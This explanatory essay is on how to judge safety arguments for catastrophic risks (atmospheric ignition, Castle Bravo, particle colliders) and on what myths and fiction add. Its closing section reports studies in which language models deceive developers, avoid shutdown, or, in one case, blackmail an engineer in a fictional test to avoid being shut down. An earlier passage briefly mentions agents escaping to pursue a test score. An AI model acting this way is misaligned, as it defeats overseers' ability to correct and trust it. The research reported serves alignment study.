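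Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. According to *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the ratio of losses to gains, or safety factor, was in the thousands at the lower temperatures and fell to a minimum of about 1.6 as the air got hotter. That minimum applies only at billions of degrees. A bomb would also have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature, because energetic particles would escape from a smaller ball before they could share their energy. By the post's estimate, the Trinity bomb fell short of this by a factor of about a hundred million.

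LA-602 nonetheless ends by leaving open a "distant possibility that some other less simple mode of burning" could sustain itself. It adds that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do catastrophic damage worldwide through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

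Oak Ridge National Laboratory did some of that work in the early 1950s with a purpose-built accelerator. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly what the data were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei proved less likely to fuse than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published a more general analysis, *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, and concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation under any circumstances.

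The physicists were therefore right, but much of the best evidence came after they had acted. Teller acknowledged this in October 1945, when he wrote to his colleague Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

### Where "three in a million" came from

Popular accounts often say that the Manhattan Project accepted a chance of about three in a million of destroying the world. The figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's interview with Compton, published in *The American Weekly* in 1959. In Buck's account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would not have proceeded if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly below that. The figure has changed in retelling,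 and Horgan gives it as one in three million, nine times smaller.

In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated Buck's number in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe answered that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. Soon after the war, however, he had told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to *Time*.

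LA-602 supports Bethe on one point, which is that a safety factor is a ratio of two rates of energy flow and can't be turned into odds without further assumptions, whether the ratio is 1.6 or several thousand. If the physics in the report is right, ignition is impossible, as Bethe said, but in 1945 a careful person could reasonably have put a small probability on its being wrong. Compton may have had something like that in mind, though these accounts don't record how he reached a figure.

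People now cite this story in arguments about AI. In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the Manhattan Project had thought it might ignite the atmosphere and had gone ahead with a test anyway, and feared that competition with China would lead to similar risks. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* objects that calculations had ruled out ignition before the test. That is closer to the truth than Zhao's version, although the physicists lacked measurements they wanted.

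### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, weapon designers at Los Alamos got a different calculation badly wrong. In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the predicted yield at five to six megatons (millions of tons of TNT), and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts it at six to seven. The actual yield was 15 megatons. *CASTLE BRAVO* (2013), an official history, reports that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and that about 665 islanders received too much radiation. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

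The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. About 40 percent of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which they expected to contribute to the explosion. The rest was lithium-7, which they expected to do very little. On this account, fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 too and made extra fusion fuel. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, cite Bravo as an example of a model that was too narrow. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on the lawsuits against particle colliders, repeats the explanation and raises the question of whether a collider's safety argument could be flawed in the same way.

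But the lithium-7 explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick of Los Alamos call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024). They agree that scientists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. The first paper to report the reaction came out on the day of the test, and its estimate, which covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen, was about a seventh of the modern value. Yet when Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield. Livermore physicists got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect the designers misjudged something else, perhaps how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

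Bravo is still a good example of a failed calculation. Experts in a hard science, who knew that lives were at stake, were wrong by a factor of two or more. The accepted explanation of their mistake then went largely unchallenged for decades, and even a paper about how arguments go wrong repeated it.

An error as large as Bravo's would have wiped out LA-602's margin at the worst temperature, where losses were only 1.6 times gains. It would not have changed the conclusion at the temperatures a real bomb could produce, where the margin was in the thousands. Bravo's designers wanted their best estimate of the yield, which could turn out too high or too low, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted to rule out a disaster, so they pushed every doubtful number in the dangerous direction. A best estimate is a poor basis for a claim of safety unless the margin is much larger than the errors such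 estimates usually contain.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues worked out how much a possible mistake should change a risk estimate. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure estimates the chance only if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may contain an unnoticed mistake.

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. P(X) is the probability of X, and P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways. It can happen although the argument is sound, which has probability P(X|A) × P(A), or it can happen when the argument is unsound, which has probability P(X|not A) × P(not A). The total is the sum:

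P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A report supplies only P(X|A). Declaring disaster impossible sets P(X|A) to zero, but the second half of the sum remains.

In their worked example, Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. They also suppose that a flaw would probably not matter, so that the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in a thousand as well. The sum is then:

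P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, which I will call argument failure, so lowering the original estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

The answer depends heavily on how likely catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk is only about two in a billion. A possible flaw also matters much less when the stated risk is high. An extra one in a million would be negligible next to the 3 percent chance of extinction from AI that the tournament experts estimated.

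To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked at retracted scientific papers. One statistical model estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. They also cite a study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors. These figures are only a rough guide, because a safety report on a collider gets far more attention than an ordinary medical paper, and many errors don't change a paper's conclusion. On the other hand, many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

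It is easier to look for flaws in one part of an argument at a time. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

- A theory can leave out something that nobody has discovered. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because he did not know that radioactive decay heats it.
- A model can apply a good theory to the wrong picture of the situation, for instance by omitting a reaction that matters.
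- A calculation can contain a plain mistake. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The argument is sound only if all three parts are correct. Hamming could vouch for the calculations at Los Alamos, but he had doubts about the numbers that went into them.

### The collider reports

Ord and colleagues used particle colliders as their main test case. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision could destroy the Earth in one of three ways. It might create a tiny black hole that swallowed the planet. It might produce a clump of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might shift empty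 space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and leave nothing alive.

Physicists' main answer was the cosmic-ray argument, which Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used in 1983. Fast particles from space have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with far more energy than a collider can supply. The Moon and the stars are still there, so such collisions are very unlikely to be dangerous. The argument is attractive because it needs little theory. The collisions have already happened many times under the actual laws of physics, including any we don't yet know.

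The comparison between cosmic rays and colliders is imperfect because what their collisions create can move at very different speeds. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates keeps moving fast and may pass through. Beams that collide head-on in a collider can create something almost at rest, which has more time to interact. In 1999 Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and a colleague addressed this problem for strange matter by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strange matter these collisions made, and new stars would absorb it. If it were dangerous, stars would explode more often than astronomers observe. Dar and his colleagues concluded that the risk was below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

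That conclusion takes about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the stated risk. (A flaw would not mean that disaster was likely, of course, so the two numbers measure different things.)

In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so even if particle collisions destroyed most planets, observers on the few that remained would see a long history of safety. This is called an observer selection effect. The problem is worst for vacuum decay, a change in empty space itself, since nobody could see it happen elsewhere and live.

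Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this selection effect by using when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues note that the correction depends on a complicated model of when planets form.

The episode can support either side. Experts had accepted a safety argument that turned out to be flawed, so the chance of a flaw is not negligible. But the collider still looked safe after Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, which is a reason to estimate a fairly low chance of disaster given a flaw when there is independent evidence from nature.

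For the LHC, the worry was mostly about black holes. Physicists had assumed that any they made would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that Stephen Hawking predicted and nobody has observed. Critics asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied in 2008 with a series of arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed:

1. Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay quickly.
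2. If they did not decay, those made by cosmic rays would have to lose their electric charge quickly to pass harmlessly through the Earth. Known physics suggests that black holes that cannot decay could not do that either.
3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to consume the Earth within its natural lifetime, or grow fast enough to have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are very dense old stars that astronomers can still see.

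Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ord and colleagues praised the design of the argument but did not think it settled the question. They calculated that if society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC (the number of people who could die multiplied by the chance of disaster), the chance of disaster would have to be below about one in 6.5 million, given a population of 6.5 billion. If the safety argument had a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody could claim a figure that low without further argument.

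Giddings and Mangano's work arguably goes a long way toward supplying a safety argument that doesn't depend on any single step. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, black holes would have to form, fail to decay, lose their charge, and grow quickly, yet leave dense stars intact. A mistake in the case against one of these conditions would not make the case against the others false. Ord and colleagues are right that nobody has put a defensible number on the remaining risk, but their figure of 0.15 percent is an illustration, not evidence that the true chance is higher. The LHC has now run for years without harm, although observer selection limits how reassuring that is.

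### Could the formula block every experiment?

No argument is certain to be sound, so the formula never gives a risk of exactly zero. Critics have objected that it would therefore forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to the pencil is just as likely to do so, and the two imaginary risks cancel out.

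This reasoning works for pencils but helps less with a new experiment. A determined critic can nearly always describe some mechanism for disaster, however far-fetched, and then the risks on each side no longer cancel exactly. Someone has to judge whether the mechanism is plausible enough to count. The mechanisms proposed for the atmosphere and the colliders were plausible enough, because physicists could write down the reactions they feared. A critic who cannot describe any mechanism has given no reason to think that going ahead is more dangerous than stopping.

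Doubt about the argument behind a risk estimate of one in a billion raises the estimate, because so small a figure can hardly fall but could rise a great deal. Others have said that extra uncertainty could just as well lower a risk as raise it, which is true of a risk of 50 percent.

Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10 percent chance that the true figure is one in a million. The average is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

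The formula also does not make every small probability suspect. People trust the odds of a lottery, which can be smaller than one in a million, because they know exactly how it works and can compare the odds with the results of many draws. Nobody can check the probability of the world ending in this way. The formula estimates a risk but does not determine how much risk is worth taking, and a project with large benefits may justify some.

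### Checks a reader can make

Most people who have to act on a safety calculation cannot redo it, but they can still learn a good deal about how far to trust it.

Anyone assessing such a calculation can begin by asking what evidence of safety would remain if the main argument failed. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in a million if the flaws are unrelated. A second argument adds little if it depends on the same data or theory as the first, because both can fail together. In the LHC case, the observed ages of dense stars are useful evidence because they do not depend on whether Hawking was right that black holes evaporate.

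How far to trust a calculation also depends on who has tried to find mistakes in it. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two exchange criticism over several rounds. The second team should include people from other fields who have nothing to gain from the project. Immunologists saw problems with mirror bacteria that chemists had missed, and it took a cosmologist and a philosopher to spot the observer selection effect. Reviewers also need permission, which Hamming lacked, to question the assumptions.

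A reader should then ask which important numbers someone has measured, and whether they did so before the decision. The Oak Ridge measurements came in the 1950s but would have been more useful in 1945. If a number can't be measured, analysts should use a value that overstates the danger and show that the conclusion still holds. A calculation is also more trustworthy if the same method has correctly predicted smaller, more frequent events.

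Finally, the people in charge should decide how much risk they will accept before they see the result. Otherwise, those who have spent years on a project may accept whatever number comes out. In Buck's story the calculated risk was only slightly below Compton's limit, which raises the question of which number came first. The limit should also be stated in terms that people can judge. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting later generations.

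The limit has to cover the risk from a flawed argument as well as the risk stated in the report. If Compton had thought there was a one in a thousand chance of a flaw in the calculations, he would have needed good reason to believe that, even if they were flawed, the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in a thousand.

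## What myths and fiction can add to the case for caution

The physicists who feared igniting the atmosphere could check their worry against reaction rates and energy losses, but many warnings about technology start from a story. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) used the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster to introduce readers of *Fortune* magazine to the dangers of computers, and people who write about AI still use both. Such stories are poor evidence that a technology is dangerous, because they are invented, but they can help a developer notice or understand a danger.

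### The stories and their usual morals

In Hesiod's poems, written around 700 BC, Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to humans. Zeus chains him up, has an eagle eat his liver, and sends humans Pandora, who opens a jar full of evils. People use the theft to argue that humans should leave some powers alone, and the jar to argue that nobody can take back a discovery. But in *Prometheus Bound*, a later play usually attributed to Aeschylus, Prometheus is a benefactor who also taught humans writing and medicine, and Zeus is a tyrant.

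Icarus escapes from Crete on wings his father Daedalus made from feathers and wax. He flies too close to the sun, the wax melts and he drowns. In Ovid's version, Daedalus warns his son not to fly too high or too low, where spray would soak the feathers, and Daedalus himself lands safely. The myth is usually read as a warning against ambition, but an engineer could read it as a story about using a sound machine outside its limits.

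Two other stories are about servants that get out of control. In a Jewish legend, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague brings a clay figure, the golem, to life. In one version he forgets to deactivate it before the Sabbath, and it runs wild until he removes the name of God from its mouth. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", written in 1797, a boy enchants a broom to carry water but forgets the word that stops it. He splits it with an axe, but both halves keep carrying water and flood the house until his master returns and stops them. People use both stories to argue that nobody should start a powerful process without a reliable way to end it.

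Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, introduced the word "robot". A factory makes artificial workers so cheaply that people no longer need to work, and they stop having children. The robots revolt and kill everyone but one builder. Near the end, a manager explains that the directors never really controlled production, because the whole world wanted robots. People usually cite the play as a warning that machines will overthrow their makers. Čapek wrote in 1923 that both the factory's general manager, who thinks progress frees people from hard labour, and the builder, who thinks it demoralizes them, are right.

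### Two morals from *Frankenstein*

In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, a student named Victor Frankenstein builds a living creature and runs away as soon as it opens its eyes. The creature teaches itself to speak, but everyone it approaches drives it off, and it begins to kill. It promises to leave humans alone if Victor makes it a companion. Victor starts work, then tears the companion apart because the two might have children who would endanger the human race. The creature takes revenge by murdering his best friend and his bride.

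Most people who mention Frankenstein mean that Victor should never have made the creature. Opponents of genetically modified crops called them "frankenfoods" for that reason. The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued in *Love Your Monsters* that Victor's crime was to abandon the creature. In a later talk, Latour (2015) said that the creature became wicked because its maker had left it. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, he concluded that people should raise their technologies as they would their children. Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters?* contrasts this view with Elon Musk's comparison of AI to summoning the devil.

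Hamilton, in *Love Your Scapegoats*, replied that the plot would have to change to serve as a parable about the environment. In his version, Victor is only a nervous assistant who flees in disgust. The real creator is his chemistry professor, who stays and glories in what he has made. A creator who stays with his creation may therefore be proud of it without being careful.

Shelley's *Frankenstein* supports both the moral that Victor was wrong to create the creature and the moral that he was wrong to abandon it. Victor, close to death, warns a friend against ambition, while the creature says that misery made it cruel. The novel does not show what would have happened if Victor had stayed. A developer who drew the first moral would stop before the first experiment, while one who drew the second would go ahead and supervise the result.

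Latour's advice also assumes that care works. It suits the correctable technologies that Collingridge recommended but would be useless with an escaped mirror bacterium. The scene most relevant to that case is Victor destroying the companion because it might reproduce, but Shelley leaves open whether he was right.

### Haldane's Daedalus and Russell's Icarus

In the 1920s, two British intellectuals drew opposite conclusions from the same myth. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane gave a talk in Cambridge in February 1923 and published it as *Daedalus, or Science and the Future*. He admired Daedalus as an inventor whom the gods never punished, even for his part in the birth of the Minotaur. Haldane wrote that people had greeted every great physical invention, from fire to flying, as an insult to some god. Biological inventions, he thought, seem perverted at first, but people get used to them and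 may even build rituals around them.

Haldane's main example was growing babies outside the womb. In his imaginary essay, a student writing 150 years later reports that scientists produced the first such child in 1951 and that women now give birth to fewer than 30 percent of children. Haldane thought science would magnify injustices until ordinary people found them intolerable and ended them.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell answered in 1924 with *Icarus, or the Future of Science*. He wrote that he would have liked to agree, but long experience of statesmen and governments had made him sceptical. Daedalus taught his son to fly, and the son's rashness killed him. Russell feared the same for whole populations, because powerful groups would use science to increase their power. He expected officials to sterilize people they considered undesirable, and thought governments might one day use drugs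 to control their subjects' emotions. He argued that science had given people more power to satisfy their passions without making them kinder or more self-controlled.

Haldane and Russell disagreed mainly about politics. Haldane expected the public to correct abuses, and Russell expected rulers to commit them and get away with it. History, unlike the myth, offers evidence about which of them was right. Haldane had imagined a baby grown outside the womb in 1951, which did not happen. But Nazi Germany passed a compulsory sterilization law in 1933, and doctors sterilized about 400,000 people under it. This supports Russell's fear about one use of biology, but it does not show that the world would have been better off with less science, since the same decades brought antibiotics.

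### Wiener's literal-minded machines

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) observed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that tales of magic often assume magic is literal-minded. His main example was "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's short story about a talisman that grants wishes. A man wishes for £200. Soon an official from the factory where his son works arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and the company is offering £200 in consolation. The father wishes his son back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses his last wish to send it away.

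Wiener drew an argument about machines from this, and it needs no magic:

1. People give a machine a purpose, but their description of it leaves out things they care about.
2. The machine acts faster than they can follow, so they do not learn what is going wrong in time.
3. By the time they understand, they cannot undo the result.

He concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also gave two practical examples. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsellable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games could learn to win on points while sacrificing everything its country cared about, including national survival.

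More formally, let V be how good an outcome really is for the people who give the order, and let U be the score they tell the machine to maximize. The machine searches for the available action with the highest U. In familiar situations, U and V rise and fall together, so if the machine can find only familiar actions, the result will usually be good. As it gets better at searching, it becomes more likely to find an unusual action for which U is very high and V is terrible. On this account, a more capable machine can be more dangerous even though it has no wishes of its own.

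Arthur Samuel of IBM replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. Samuel had written the checkers program that learned to beat him, and Wiener had used checkers programs as evidence that machines can escape their makers' control. "A machine is not a genie," Samuel wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History quotes. He argued that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that follow from them under the programmer's rules. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper article from the same year in which IBM experts similarly reassured readers.

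Wiener's problem does not require a machine with a will, though Samuel was right that computers are not magic. The monkey's paw does what the father asked. The trouble comes from what Samuel called "subsidiary" intentions, because a machine can derive from its instructions a step that no programmer would have approved.

Two decades later Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and an almost paranoid obsession. Samuel had a fair case, since computers had by then done much good and caused no catastrophe. He also pointed out that Wiener had forecast poorly in 1952, when Wiener thought computers would be unable to store and process information. But Wiener's warning concerned machines too fast for people to interrupt, which were rare in 1981. OpenAI's escaped agents were pursuing a better test score, as their developers had asked.

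### Stories as evidence

People use stories to provide evidence, illustrate ideas, discover possibilities, and persuade. A story that is good for one of these purposes can be worthless for another, and stories are least useful as evidence.

In 2007, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against treating fiction as evidence in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people first mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. People ask about the nuclear war that an AI starts in *The Terminator* in the tone they would use to ask about a war in Italian history, even though hardly anyone believes these stories are prophecies.

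Yudkowsky's main objection is that a forecaster has to spread probability over many outcomes, while a novelist has to choose one. A novelist can't write that the hero has a 30 percent chance of carrying a titanium sword and a 20 percent chance of carrying a crowbar. Writers also choose outcomes that are exciting. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out, nobody makes films in which humanity dies out without warning, although that may be much more likely than a victory over robot armies.

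He also argued that people who start from a story skip most of the work of forecasting. In information theory, one bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so picking out one among 2<sup>100</sup> takes 100 bits, and the first 98 only narrow them to four. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has gone straight to one possibility without any of that evidence. This misleads sceptics as well as believers, since a person who has refuted *The Terminator* may think they have refuted the danger of AI.

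Experiments have shown that detail can make a prediction more convincing while making it less likely. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion followed by the suspension.

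The second group's scenario cannot be more likely, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. In symbols:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy and published the results in 1983. In another of their experiments, one group estimated a 2.2 percent chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated a 3.1 percent chance of a California earthquake that would cause such a flood. Naming an earthquake as the cause makes the flood easier to picture.

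People make this error less often when they count cases. Tversky and Kahneman described a health survey of men and asked what percentage had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65 percent of people gave the second group the higher figure. When people were asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only about 25 percent did. Someone judging a frightening scenario can likewise ask in how many of 100 similar projects every step would happen.

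Showing that one story is far-fetched does not show that the harm it describes is unlikely, because the harm may also come about in other ways. If a story has five steps and each has a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only about a 17 percent chance of happening. But if ten independent routes lead to the same disaster and each has a 2 percent chance, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one of them happens.

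### Stories as illustrations

An illustration is legitimate when the argument would hold without it. Wiener's use of "The Monkey's Paw" is legitimate because he makes the same point with his example of the bottle factory, and anyone can check whether real machines behave that way.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compares politicians to Treebeard, a tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who talks and thinks extremely slowly. Two hobbits try to rouse him to defend his forest from an army that is cutting it down. Amodei argues that AI moves much faster than legislation. He writes that in four years models went from barely producing a working line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act.

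These facts support the claim about speed even without the comparison to Treebeard. The comparison adds the assumption that politicians ought to hurry. In Tolkien's story the trees are already falling, so everyone knows what the danger is. But Amodei himself writes that laws drafted in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real risks, and that legislatures are often slow for good reasons. Tolkien's tree-giants also debate for three days before they march and win, so a defender of slow deliberation could use the same chapter.

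The comparison also leaves out that Amodei's company builds the technology he wants governments to control, while the hobbits who raise the alarm in the story have no part in felling the trees. His proposal to require outside testing of powerful models may well be right, but the case for it depends on evidence about what the models can do, such as attack computer systems.

### Stories that help people notice a danger

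The best defence of fiction is that it widens the range of harms people consider. Researchers cannot look for a harm that none of them has imagined, and novelists are free to imagine harms that a scientist would be embarrassed to suggest.

H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* drew on the chemist Frederick Soddy's writing about radioactivity. In the novel, scientists learn to release the energy of atoms in 1933, and nations destroy one another's cities with "atomic bombs" in the 1950s. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932. In September 1933, annoyed by a newspaper report that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", he realized that an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. The number of neutrons would double with each generation, so one neutron could become more than a million billion billion after 80 generations.

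In March 1934 Szilard sent part of the novel to the industrialist Hugo Hirst and told him that the writers' forecast might be more accurate than the scientists'. He patented the idea of a chain reaction and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. This was an early step in what became a campaign for secrecy among physicists. He later said that he knew what publication would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells".

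Szilard also recalled that he had regarded the book as only fiction and that it had not made him wonder whether such things could happen. So the novel probably didn't give him the physics, but it made him quick to see what the physics would lead to, while Rutherford, who knew far more about atoms, saw nothing to worry about.

Wells got much wrong in *The World Set Free*. His bombs explode for weeks, airmen drop them by hand, and the war leads to a sensible world government. He was right that atoms hold enormous energy that people might use as a weapon, but that idea came largely from Soddy's science. The novel is also famous because part of it came true, and nobody has counted the scientists who read other novels and prepared for the wrong danger. The European agency's collection of early warnings has the same selection bias.

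The response to the film *WarGames* (1983) is a clearer case of good practice, because President Reagan took a question from the film and got the answer from people who knew the computers. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that Reagan saw it and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could happen. Vessey investigated and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

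Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect of other people's stories is that they replace one's own thinking, so that a person who hears about links between brains and computers thinks only of the Borg, the cold cyborgs in *Star Trek*. A story probably helps someone who had not considered the subject, but it does damage if that person looks no further. A team that uses fiction to look for harms should therefore use several stories that disagree, then work out how each harm could happen without relying on the stories.

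### Stories as persuasion

Even stories that contain no new facts change what people do. In a study published in 1982, the psychologists Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter sent people door to door in Arizona to talk to homeowners about cable television. The visitors described its advantages to some homeowners and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying the same advantages. About 20 percent of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 47 percent of the second.

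A story can move people who would ignore a table of probabilities. That is useful when a danger is real but hard to picture, and the philosopher Hans Jonas thought fear should guide decisions about such dangers. But a story can make a mistaken warning just as persuasive. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) took up J. B. S. Haldane's idea of babies grown outside the womb, and opponents of in vitro fertilization cited the novel for decades. It made their fears vivid, but most of those fears have not come true, and no government has set up hatcheries like the ones Huxley described.

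Enthusiasts use stories in the same way. A film about a cure that arrives too late, or a novel in which clever machines have ended poverty, can make delay seem cruel. Anyone persuaded by a cautionary or an optimistic story should look for the estimate of harm or benefit behind it before acting.

### Stories that AI models learn from

Stories about AI may affect the technology they describe, unlike a novel about an earthquake, because companies train AI models on enormous amounts of text, including these stories. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) that people could create evil AI because some of them had worried that AI would be evil. A model trained on many stories about treacherous machines might treat treachery as normal behaviour for an AI.

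The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* answered critics who had told the group to stop publishing frightening scenarios. It argued that later training, in which developers reward particular behaviour, matters far more than the text a model is first trained on, and that adding one more story to that text makes very little difference. It added that if bad stories could make models worse, good stories should make them better.

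Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small language models from scratch and varying only the material about AI. They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of which was harmful but tempting, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any later training. The researchers had written training documents around the first set of questions but not the second.

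| Training text | Questions related to the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones, as the AI Futures Project would have hoped. The effect persisted after further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra bad examples also ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the added documents included mock research papers and news reports, and the filter removed factual writing about AI along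 with novels. The models also only chose between two written options, which is very different from acting.

OpenAI then tried the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, and published the results in March 2026 as *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* Documents about good and bad AI still shifted the answers to Tice and colleagues' questions in the expected directions, but by less. The models trained on the two sets of documents did not differ consistently in more realistic conversations or in tasks where they acted as agents. On a few tests, the model trained on documents about bad AI behaved better, which the researchers could not explain.

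In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why an earlier Claude model had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They mainly blamed gaps in the model's safety training, which had hardly covered tool use. They think the model then fell back on expectations about AI that it had most likely learned from science fiction. Ars Technica mentioned only the science fiction in its headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

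Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AIs that were not about blackmail, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In related experiments, improvements from the documents about Claude's principles lasted through later training. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what the stories need to contain. Their result may differ from OpenAI's because Anthropic's documents explained at length why an AI should act well, but nobody has tested the two sets of documents side by side.

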